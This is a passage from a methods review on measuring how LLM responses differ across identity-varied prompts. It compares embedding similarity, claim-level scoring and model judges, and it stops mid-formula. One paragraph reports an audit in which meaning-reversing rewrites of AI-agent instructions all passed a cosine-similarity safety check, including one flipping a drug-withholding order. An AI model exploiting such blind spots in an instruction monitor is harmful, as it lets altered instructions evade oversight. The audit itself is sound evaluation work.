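Two pairs of short texts that Xu and colleagues took from model responses show the opposite failure. The texts in the first pair share few words, but both state that AI is spreading through industries as technology advances. In the second pair, a software engineer plans to improve her skills with a master's degree in computer science, while a mechanical engineer wants to improve his qualifications with one in engineering management. Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, gives the first pair a similarity of 0.61 and the second 0.62. SimCSE, another encoder, gives 0.64 and 0.84, so it scores the texts about different degrees as much more similar than the paraphrases. The claim-level score that Xu and colleagues propose is 0.89 for the first pair and 0.27 for the second.

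The second pair shows that an encoder can miss a change in advice, but it doesn't show that gender caused the change. Xu and colleagues read the pair as gender bias, with the model steering a woman toward technical study and an equally qualified man toward leadership. However, the two engineers also have different professions, which alone could justify different degrees.

Paraphrasing a sentence usually means replacing most of its words, whereas reversing its meaning may take only one change. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the overlap in wording with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct tokens that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Naturally written reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original sentence, and complete rewrites with the same meaning had about 0.06. An encoder that responds mainly to wording will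 therefore place the reversal closer to the original.

Frias audited a safety check that compares an instruction for an AI agent with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the pair scored 0.9608. Moving the threshold would hardly have helped, because the rewrites that changed the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993.

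Embedding distance did worse at detecting changes in obligation or quantity than at detecting negation. On two sets of instructions, its AUC for telling faithful rewrites from negated ones was 0.43 and 0.44, slightly below chance. The AUC was 0.00 and 0.13 when "must" became "should", and 0.16 and 0.07 when a quantity or unit changed. Both kinds of change matter in advice, where a model might tell one user that she could ask for more money and another that he must, or recommend $105,000 to one and $120,000 to the other.

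#### Does the encoder register "not" at all?

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine recent encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. For example, bge-base scored the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88.

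Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard dataset of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On average across encoders, a sentence was closer to its negation than to its partner in 99 percent of the pairs with the lowest ratings and 52 percent of those rated 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77 percent. The encoders thus placed a negated sentence about as far from the original as a sentence that people would rate "roughly equivalent" but different in some important detail.

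Comparisons like the one with the polar bears mix two effects, since the negation also keeps more of the original words. Frias separates them with four kinds of rewrite. Here is the design applied to the advice "Negotiate your salary before you accept the offer":

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice | "Negotiate the salary before you accept the offer" | "Don't say yes until you have discussed pay" |
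| Opposite advice | "Negotiate your salary after you accept the offer" | "Say yes first and bring up pay later" |

The usual test compares the top right cell with the bottom left one. Frias ran it on nine encoder configurations and two tasks, and the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases, so the encoders appeared to rank meaning backwards. Comparing the top and bottom cells within each column gave the same configurations an AUC between 0.44 and 0.82. On the hardest comparison, between rewrites with similar wording, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Some encoders can therefore detect a reversal, but the one in the audited safety check performed at chance.

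The corpus is small, with ten pairs per cell and task, one annotator, and only short software and clinical instructions, but it does explain why encoders look worse in simple negation tests than they are. For a fairness study, however, the simple test is often the realistic one, because two responses to the same prompt are usually paraphrases with very different wording. A one-word change in the advice has to be detectable despite those differences.

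#### Remedies for negation

Developers can retrain the encoder. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had a language model write sets of contrasting sentences with negation and hedging, and trained encoders further on them. Cao warns that such training can make an encoder worse at other tasks and leaves the encoder as it is, changing only how much each position in the embedding counts. For a text $t$, a paraphrase $p$ and a negation $n$, the contribution of position $k$ to telling the last two apart is

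$$v_k = \frac{t_k p_k}{\|t\|\,\|p\|} - \frac{t_k n_k}{\|t\|\,\|n\|}$$

The sum of $v_k$ over all positions is the similarity to the paraphrase minus the similarity to the negation, which should be positive. Cao averages each $v_k$ over many examples, rescales the averages so that the largest is 1, and gives position $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{a\bar{v}_k}$, where $\bar{v}_k$ is the rescaled average. A larger $a$ emphasizes negation more and topic less. The weighting improved negation detection on both simple and complex tests.

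When the decisive detail is a number, there is no need for an encoder. Researchers can extract the recommended salaries and subtract them.

### Length, format and tone

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show how features other than content can dominate a cosine even with an ideal encoder. They assume that the encoder stores content in one part of the embedding, $c$, and everything else, such as style and length, in another part, $z$. The cosine similarity of responses A and B is then

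$$\cos(e_A, e_B) = \frac{c_A \cdot c_B + z_A \cdot z_B}{\sqrt{\|c_A\|^2 + \|z_A\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_B\|^2 + \|z_B\|^2}}$$

If the numbers in $z$ are much larger than those in $c$, they determine most of the result. In this invented example, each part has two numbers:

| Comparison | Response A (content; style) | Response B (content; style) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different advice, same style | (1, 0; 3, 0) | (0, 1; 3, 0) | 0.9 |
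| Same advice, different style | (1, 0; 3, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 3) | 0.1 |

Real encoders mix the two parts, so researchers can't simply drop $z$. In Frias's audit, all nine configurations distinguished similar from different wording almost perfectly when the meaning stayed the same, with AUCs of at least 0.975.

Length has an effect of its own. Suppose that the embedding of a response is the average of its sentences' embeddings, that these all have length 1, and that different sentences are at right angles to each other. This is a simplification, because sentences in one response usually have related embeddings, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

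- Two five-sentence responses share four sentences, and the fifth gives different advice. The cosine is 4/5, a distance of 0.20.
- Two twenty-sentence responses share 19 sentences and differ in the last one. The cosine is 19/20, a distance of 0.05.
- One response has five sentences, and the other has the same five plus five more. The cosine is $5/\sqrt{5 \times 10}$, or 0.71, a distance of 0.29.

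The same change in advice moves the score a quarter as much in the longer responses, and padding moves it more than changing the advice does.

There is less direct evidence on length and style than on names. In one case, Li and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how likely a short comment was to express gratitude. Length, punctuation and capital letters together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the estimates. That is reassuring for short comments and a score trained on a single emotion, but it may not hold for advice, which can run to several hundred words and switch between paragraphs and bulleted lists.

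Li and colleagues suggest rewriting texts to a comparable length, a standard structure and a neutral tone before computing the embeddings. This takes another language model, which may alter the content. The rewriting may also remove what the researcher is looking for. In Tan and Lee's study, a patronising "Honey" was part of how the model treated the other person. Length can matter too, since a response half as long may contain half as much help. A safer approach is to keep the original responses and check how well the difference in word count predicts the embedding distance. If word count accounts for most of the distance, the researcher should report the difference in length as a separate result.

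#### Text that the encoder never processes

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and software often discards any text beyond it without a warning. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. If two 400-word responses share their first 256 tokens but recommend different salaries in the last paragraph, the distance between them is 0. For this reason, Manchanda and Shivaswamy used only summaries of fewer than 250 words and tested each encoder only on texts within its limit.

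Researchers should count the tokens before computing any scores. They can choose an encoder with a higher limit or split long responses into passages and average the embeddings. Averaging includes the last paragraph but dilutes its effect, as in the twenty-sentence example, so comparing corresponding passages directly can be better.

### Why a cosine of 0.9 has no fixed meaning

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but many encoders use only a small part of that range because their embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. This raises every score. In the style example, if all texts had the 3 in the same position, even two texts with nothing else in common would have a similarity of 0.9. Developers mostly train encoders to rank related texts above unrelated ones, and a ranking can be correct whether the unrelated pairs score 0.1 or 0.8.

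The similarity scale varies between encoders. In Cao's results, most encoders gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 for sentence pairs that people rated between 0 and 0.2 out of 1, while those in the E5 family gave similarities between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.9 may therefore indicate a close paraphrase with one encoder and two unrelated sentences with another. The scale also varied in the name test, where the average similarity after names were swapped was 0.95 for gte-base and 0.77 for all-mpnet-base-v2. However, gte-base had a slightly worse AUC on the original paragraphs, at 0.208 against 0.233.

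#### The argument of Steck and colleagues

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, argue that some cosine similarities are arbitrary. They study simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Each model has an embedding for every user and every film. It predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their embeddings, which multiplies the two embeddings position by position and adds the results.

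Suppose a user has the embedding (3, 1) and two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions, which are dot products, are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Dividing the user's first number by 3 and multiplying each film's first number by 3 changes the user to (1, 1) and the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, it doesn't favour either version.

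Whether this happens depends on the penalty that developers add during training to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Steck and colleagues prove that one common penalty allows any such rescaling, and that another gives a unique answer that may still not match similarity in meaning. They expect similar or larger problems in deep models, which include text encoders, but their proofs do not cover those models.

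Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity comes from training on dot products and then measuring angles. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the rescaling above is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Bouhsine adds that developers train this way for sentence-transformers, the family that includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2. Normalizing embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't help, since (3, 1) and (3, −1) would still point in different directions from (1, 1) and (1, −1).

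The reply weakens the case against the encoders that fairness studies use most, but the E5 results show that their scores still lack a common scale. The reply also leaves open which function of the angle to average. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so both measures rank individual pairs in the same order, but they can disagree once distances are averaged. For example, cosine distances of 0 and 0.2 have the same average as two distances of 0.1, but the average straight-line distance is 0.32 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

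Researchers can make similarity scores easier to interpret by placing them between two reference points from the same encoder. If unrelated responses average 0.70 and paraphrases average 0.95, a similarity of 0.90 between variants is (0.90 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70), or 80 percent of the way from unrelated to equivalent. If another encoder gives 0.10 and 0.85 for the same reference pairs, a similarity of 0.70 would be at the same point.

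### Social associations in the encoder itself

Encoders learn from human writing, in which some occupations appear more often with women and others with men. Manchanda and Shivaswamy's review of earlier work notes that Rakivnenko and colleagues found in 2024 that many encoders associate particular occupations with one gender. Using such an encoder to test another model for the same bias can distort the results.

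Suppose one position in the embedding tracks gender, and "she" and "nurse" each add 1 to it while "he" and "surgeon" each subtract 1. One model tells a woman that she could become a nurse and a man that he could become a surgeon. The totals are 2 and −2, a gap of 4. Another model swaps the careers, so both totals are 0. Both models recommended different careers to the two users, but the responses differ on this position only when the advice is stereotyped. Masking the pronouns makes the gap 2 for both models.

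The associations names carry also affect embeddings. Manchanda and Shivaswamy put 20 names into the same short text about an experienced physician and compared the embeddings from a multilingual encoder. The similarity was 0.80 for Timothy and Gregory, 0.64 for Timothy and Luis, and 0.87 for Vishwanathan and Yashraj. Someone who didn't know this could conclude that a model treats Timothy and Luis more differently than Timothy and Gregory, even if all three received the same text apart from the name. Cultural origin is not the only explanation, since Yannik was about as close to Yashraj (0.85) and Yang (0.84) as Nguyen was to Yang (0.85), and spelling may also play a part.

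Masking removes the names and pronouns but leaves any associations among the remaining words. Comparing encoders from different developers may expose some of these associations, but encoders trained on similar text can share the same bias.

### Testing an encoder before using it

Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed ways to measure social concepts in text. None had fully ruled out that its score reflected something else, such as topic or style, and six had no substantial evidence on this. Researchers studying prompt variants can run a basic check for this problem on a few dozen responses before the main experiment.

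1. **Build pairs with known answers.** Take real responses from the study and write the four kinds of rewrite in Frias's table for each. Include changes to a number and from "must" to "should". Add copies that differ only in the user's name or pronouns, and pairs of unrelated responses. The copies show how much distance the identity words create by themselves.

2. **Have someone else write a second set.** Frias tried to repair the safety check by taking word overlap into account. The repaired version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of instructions but only 0.53 on a set written separately, where 0.5 is chance.

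3. **Use several unrelated encoders.** Li and colleagues computed their gratitude score in eight ways, with two encoders, two methods of pooling and two ways of cleaning the text. Agreement between the versions was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical scores. But the encoders were all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and its close relative all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which are likely to share the same weaknesses. Encoders from different developers make a stricter test. Their raw scores will differ, so compare how they rank the pairs or place the scores between reference points first.

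4. **Score the responses with and without masking.** Do this for the known pairs as well as the real ones. If masking makes two responses identical although they recommend different things, the mask is too broad.

5. **Compare the scores with human judgements.** Xu and colleagues asked annotators which of two responses was closer in meaning to a third, or whether they were equally close. Sentence-BERT agreed with the final human label in 69 percent of cases, SentenceT5 in 75 percent and SimCSE in 77 percent. A simple count of shared words reached 61 percent. The annotators themselves agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.395, so part of the disagreement lies in the task. Raters should not know which identity each response was for, and it helps to ask them separately about content and tone, because a single rating of similarity can't show which of the two an encoder has missed.

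## Comparing responses claim by claim or with a model as judge

A cosine distance of 0.2 doesn't show which piece of advice differed, or whether any did. Researchers can instead compare the text directly, either by splitting each response into claims and checking every claim against the other response, or by giving both responses to a language model and asking how similar they are.

### FiSCo's score

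Xu and colleagues call their claim-based method FiSCo, short for Fine-grained Semantic Comparison. It scores a pair of responses in three steps.

1. A language model extracts the claims from each response. FiSCo uses RefChecker for this, an open-source tool for finding false statements in model output, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object.
2. A language model (the checker) compares each claim with the full text of the other response and labels it. The label is "entailment" if the other response fully supports the claim, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the claim, and "neutral" if it does neither.
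3. A formula combines the labels from both directions:

$$S = \frac{\alpha C_E + \beta C_N + \gamma C_C}{C_E + C_N + C_C}$$

Here $C_E$, $C_N$ and $C_C$ are the numbers of entailments, neutral claims and contradictions, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights between 0 and 1. By default $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 0, so the score is the share of claims that the other response supports. One minus the score can serve as a distance.

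Suppose the responses in the career example contain four claims each:

| Response to the woman | Label | Response to the man | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find out what marketing managers earn" | entailment | "Research the usual pay for marketing managers" | entailment |
| "Ask for a salary of $105,000" | contradiction | "Ask for a salary of $120,000" | contradiction |
| "Ask for flexible hours" | neutral | "Ask for equity" | neutral |
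| "Get the final terms in writing" | entailment | "Make sure you have the final terms on paper" | entailment |

There are four entailments, two neutral claims and two contradictions, so the default score is 4/8, or 0.5.

Replacing the two salary figures with a signing bonus for her and a company car for him turns the contradictions into neutral claims, because neither response rules out what the other suggests. The next table shows the scores for both versions under three weights for neutral claims.

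| Neutral weight $\beta$ | Conflicting salaries | Bonus and car instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The default neutral weight doesn't distinguish the two versions, because it treats omissions and contradictions alike. A higher weight separates them, but at a weight of 1, two responses that share only half their advice count as identical. When Xu and colleagues varied the weight on synthetic responses, the p-values of FiSCo's significance test became unstable as the weight approached 1, and they advise staying below 0.8. They explain that most differences between responses are omissions and that contradictions are rare. They still suggest a weight of 1 for tasks such as rewriting a text in another tone, and keep the default for hiring, healthcare and education.

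Other scoring schemes treat contradictions as much worse than omissions. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of how people and language models write together, instructs its model judge to reserve scores of 0 to 2 out of 10 for contradictions and usually give 7 to 9 when one text only lacks some of the other's detail. This scale would suit career advice poorly, because omissions may be the main way a model treats two people differently there. It is safest to report the three counts next to the score.

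Scoring the two directions separately also helps. If the man receives all four of the woman's claims and four more, his response entails all of her claims, but half of his claims are neutral. The combined score is 8/12, or 0.67, and it would be the same if she had received the longer list. The separate shares, 4/4 for her claims and 4/8 for his, show that she received only part of what he did.

### How well the score matches known labels

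To validate the score, Xu and colleagues first built 600 synthetic pairs. GPT-4o wrote a list of claims in answer to a question, then deleted, contradicted, reworded or replaced some of them, or added new ones. Since the researchers knew every edit, they could calculate how similar the two versions should be. FiSCo agreed with these labels at a rate of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the best embedding methods, SimCSE and SentenceT5.

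This test favours FiSCo because the labels come from the same scheme as its score. For instance, a contradiction lowers the label by a fixed amount, and the effect of a deletion depends on the neutral weight. An encoder has no access to that scheme. The pairs were also fairly easy to score from wording alone, since a simple word count reached 0.79.

The human-annotated set from the encoder tests is fairer, and there the lead shrinks to 0.80 against 0.77 for SimCSE. Annotators had to ignore the order of the points and consider how much of the reference response's meaning each of the other two matched, which is close to what FiSCo counts. Agreement between annotators was modest (a kappa of 0.395), and a verifier settled their disagreements. Cases still unresolved after three rounds were left out, so the final set probably lacks some of the hardest comparisons.

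An agreement rate of 0.80 includes some agreement by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with human labels. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 85 percent of the labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49.

The choice of checker may matter more than the three-point lead over SimCSE. Xu and colleagues scored 400 pairs of responses with three other models in place of Llama 70B, their usual checker. The rank correlation with the original scores was 0.57 for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and 0.50 for GPT-4.1 nano. They call this high consistency, citing tiny p-values, but those only show that the correlations aren't zero. At a correlation of 0.5, one checker's ranking accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other's. Two researchers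 using FiSCo with different checkers could therefore flag different prompts. Newer models may agree better, but that needs testing before anyone relies on a single checker.

Extraction can also be inconsistent. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had the open-weight model Gemma 4 list the subject-relation-object triples in two documents and scored the overlap, counting only exact matches. Identical documents should score 100, but they averaged 58 because the model extracted different triples each time. One sentence about the naming of a ship scored 33 against itself because one pass used "the half-built sloop" as a subject and the other used the ship's name, "Stork". Because of this noise, pairs of documents that differed by an altered sentence outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40 percent of the time.

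FiSCo is less prone to this problem because it checks each claim against the whole of the other response, which can support the claim in different words. A researcher can test for the problem by scoring some responses against themselves. Any score below 1 means there was an error in extracting or checking the claims.

### Asking a model for a similarity score

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it to score how similar two responses are, without comparing individual claims. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, did this to study how the style of a prompt affects the response. They took 15 questions without a correct answer, such as whether honesty is more important than politeness, and rewrote each in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and heavy with jargon. GPT-4.1 answered every version. It was then given the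 original question and its original response, and rated how similar the response to each restyled version was to the original, from 0 (completely different) to 5 (the same meaning and intent).

GPT-4.1 also rated the questions themselves and judged the restyled ones nearly equivalent to the originals, with averages of 4.28 to 5.00 depending on the style, but the responses averaged only 3.11 to 3.67. As in the LangFair example, there is no baseline score for repeated responses to the same prompt, so these averages can't show that style alone changed the responses a great deal. Sotic and Kamps also caution that GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the responses, so middling scores may partly reflect the model's own uncertainty.

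The same procedure works for identity cues, with the woman's and the man's prompts in place of the two styles. Its main weakness is that readers can't tell from a single number what changed. Sotic and Kamps read all the responses to one question, which asked for a ranking of six societal values. The aggressive version led to a different order and no explanations, while the conversational one led to several alternative rankings instead of one, but either change could receive a similarity score of 3.

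### Can judges detect a change in meaning?

Aksoy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They took Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences and changed one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date. Seven models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored how similar the original and altered passages were on a scale from 0 to 100.

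Every model gave the lowest average score to negation and the highest to the swap of "and" and "or". This is encouraging because in the encoder tests, a negated sentence often scored higher than a paraphrase. But the study didn't include paraphrases, and Aksoy and colleagues point out that the models may simply score any inserted "not" as a major change.

*SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of software incidents, includes a check with both kinds of edit. Claude Opus 4.6 rephrased 90 reference summaries, changing as much of the wording as possible while preserving the meaning. A second set of edits changed the meaning while keeping as much of the wording as possible. The judges gave the rephrased summaries an average score of 0.99 and the altered ones 0.17. The encoders in Frias's audit could not separate such cases. But the altered summaries differed in substance throughout, so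 the result doesn't show that a judge would detect a single changed recommendation.

Long responses are a problem for model judges, as they were for embeddings. When Aksoy and colleagues negated one sentence in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 percent of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for only 16 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed the change and still given a high score because one sentence is a small part of a passage that long. Either way, if a model reversed one piece of advice in a long response to a woman, a researcher using this judge would see a score close to that of an identical copy.

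The two models also use the scale differently. GPT-4o gave a single sentence and its negation an average score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 52. A fixed threshold is therefore no more reliable with a judge than with an encoder.

The wording of the instructions also affects the scores. With the original instructions, which described what each quarter of the scale meant, Gemma 4 gave passages with a negated sentence an average of 81. The average rose to 91 without those descriptions and fell to 64 with a rubric that reserved the top scores for equivalent texts. On negated passages, GPT-4o mostly used the scale as a short list of categories rather than a continuous range. 78 percent of its scores were exactly 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, which are the edges of the four quarters.

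#### Agreement with people

Model judges agree with people fairly well on some tasks involving meaning. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 sets of five responses according to how the responses in each set grouped by meaning. The judge's score matched exactly in 66 percent of cases and was within one point in 91 percent.

A strict judge can be right when it accepts a pair and still reject many good pairs. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two models to check whether edits to customer reviews had changed only what they were meant to. Of the pairs that both models accepted, 94 percent were correct by human labels, compared with 83 percent of all pairs. But the models rejected half of the correct edits, partly for awkward phrasing or for changes that the human labels didn't cover. In a study of identity cues, a judge this strict would report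 many differences unrelated to the advice.

Other evidence favours encoders. *HUME* (2025) compared encoders, people and nine language models on standard tasks that include rating the similarity of sentences. The best encoder scored higher than every language model in each category of task. Most of these tasks don't test small reversals, where encoders do worst, but the results are a reason not to assume that the more expensive method is always better.

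Cosine similarity and a judge can give different results for the same texts. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for rewording text without changing its meaning, reports a rank correlation of only 0.57 between cosine similarity and how often a judge found the meaning unchanged.

### Order, identity cues and repeat runs

#### The order of the texts

The order in which a judge reads two responses can affect its verdict. Norman and colleagues showed models every pair in both orders and measured how far each model's rate of choosing the first response departed from one half. At temperature 0, the departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. The departure was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly preferred one position but gave almost the same verdicts when the test was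 repeated, so repeating the question in the same order won't reveal this bias.

These models were choosing the better response, and the effect of order on similarity scores may be smaller. Either way, correcting for it takes only one extra query per pair. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that averages the judge's scores from two queries, with the two texts in opposite orders.

Scores can also depend on where in the passage the altered sentence appears, and swapping the texts doesn't correct for this. Aksoy and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5 or 6 points lower when the altered sentence was in the first half of the passage than in the second. For most of the other models, the difference was at most about one point.

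#### Names and other identity cues

If a judge model is shown whom a response addresses, that identity may itself affect the judgement. No study here tests this for similarity scores, but several test it for judgements of quality, with mixed results. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that three leading models scored the same document differently when only a label in its filename changed. Documents with a label that referred to a person scored higher than those without one. Asian names were not penalised in general, but the size and direction of effects varied with the document and the label.

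*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that a stated age strongly affected models' verdicts on texts, although the models almost never mentioned age in their explanations. Neither gender nor ethnicity had a systematic effect. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), names that signalled an Indian candidate's region or caste had no significant effect on how four models scored interview transcripts. Small effects of gender on two of the scores disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

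Even an occasional reaction would matter for a study of prompt variants, because it would be included in the excess distance, as the effect of names on embeddings is. FiSCo has the same problem, since a response that addresses Lakisha doesn't strictly support the claim that Emily should ask for equity.

Researchers can mask the names, with the same precautions as for embeddings, and should not tell the judge which user received which response. As with embeddings, they can also test the judge on copies of a response that differ only in the name. If these copies score lower than exact copies, the name is affecting the judge's scores.

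#### Different scores for the same pair

A judge's responses also vary because of sampling. Aksoy and colleagues scored the same pairs of single sentences twice at the default temperature. Depending on the model, the two scores were identical for 19 to 70 percent of the pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average.

Choices between two responses are unstable too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 percent of cases on one benchmark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two good responses was better. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority, and for one question 56 percent did. Yagubyan varied the order of the responses between runs, so some of these reversals may be order effects. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have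 a 95 percent probability of matching the majority verdict of all 50. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes them hard to judge, but responses to two prompt variants are often close as well.

Random error of this kind is less harmful than a reaction to names. It affects comparisons within and between variants alike, so on average it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. It still makes the result less precise, so we need more responses or repeated scores to make up for it.

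### What each method detects, misses and costs

In *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) used encoders, small entailment models and language models to estimate how often two annotators meant the same thing, and compared the methods. An entailment model only estimates whether one text supports another, as FiSCo's checker does. The researchers treated two medical descriptions as equivalent to the extent that each entailed the other.

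Encoders did well when annotators disagreed over unrelated concepts, but their errors rose considerably when the concepts were closely related, such as a disease and a more general category that includes it. Most other methods were hardly affected, although on longer definitions closely related concepts also raised the errors of one of the two entailment models. On radiologists' descriptions of chest X-rays, the best language model's estimate of kappa was off by 0.06, the best entailment model's by 0.09 and the best encoder's by 0.20. No method was consistently best on captions of skin images.

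On one GPU, encoders handled about 1,100 pairs of short annotation sets per second, entailment models 80 to 103, and language models 1 to 1.7. The language models were small, with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering.

The number of comparisons adds to the gap. Ten responses to each of two variants make 190 pairs, counting those within each variant. An encoder processes each of the 20 responses once, and computing the 190 distances takes almost no time. A judge that sees every pair in both orders must run 380 times. With four claims per response, FiSCo needs eight checks per pair if it checks one claim at a time, which makes 1,520 checks for one prompt and 152,000 for a study with 100 prompts.

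| | Embeddings | Claims | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects best | Broad differences in content | Advice that only one response contains | Changes in meaning, even when the wording is similar |
| Often misses | Reversed advice, changed numbers | Tone and emphasis | One change in a long response |
| Main sources of error | Names, length and style | Extraction and the choice of checker | Instructions, order and random variation |
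| Shows what differed | No | Yes, claim by claim | Only if asked, and its explanation may be incomplete |
| Model runs for 20 responses | 20 | 20 extractions and 1,520 checks | 380 |

For a large study, it makes sense to compute embeddings for every response and compare claims or use a judge on a smaller set. That set should include the prompts with the largest embedding distances and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the study would never examine the cases that encoders are most likely to miss, such as two nearly identical responses that recommend different salaries.

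## Estimating how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same

Encoders, claim checkers and judges rarely give a distance of zero, even between two responses to the same prompt. To find out how much of the distance between the woman's and the man's responses is due to gender, researchers have to send each prompt several times and measure how much its responses differ from one another.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' medical decisions vary when the prompt stays the same. They submitted each of 16 invented cases ten times to a model that their software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on a yes-or-no decision 8.7 percent of the time. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled substances, a decision for which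 the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. An audit that submitted each case once for a Black patient and once for a White patient would show disagreements at about these rates even if race had no effect.

Responses vary much less on other tasks. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning a bias test with a different shuffle changed only 0.52 percent of 1.19 million multiple-choice decisions. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise on their own prompts and models.

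### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

Responses to the same prompt can vary even when the temperature is set to 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

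The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, which can change the top-scoring token when two are nearly tied. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small model on mathematics problems one at a time and then in batches of 32, 53.8 percent of the answers differed in at least one token (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

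These small differences have more chances to change a long response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its response to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

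Software that keeps the order of the additions constant removes this variation. With it, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical, though in a speed test the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Researchers can install such software on their own hardware but can't choose what a commercial provider runs. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test at temperature 0, three of the four models they ran on their own computer stopped giving inconsistent answers, but a model hosted by the company Groq still gave them in 2.3 percent of comparisons. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs at temperature 0.

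A provider that still accepts a temperature setting may not fully apply it, so the setting is worth checking. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence of actions in over 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers found that the provider's system didn't fully apply the temperature unless they also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. Once they set it, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per question.

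Temperature 0 wouldn't be a good choice even if it were perfectly repeatable. The model would always give the same response to a given prompt, but a near tie between possible next tokens could still lead to different responses to two almost identical prompts. Repeated runs would return the same two texts, so the within-variant distances would be zero and the excess distance would equal the whole distance between the two responses. All of that distance would look like an effect of identity. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses at a higher temperature, if the budget allows, and reporting error bars.

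### Subtracting the noise

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the responses to variant A and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ the responses to variant B. The between-variant distance and variant A's within-variant distance are then

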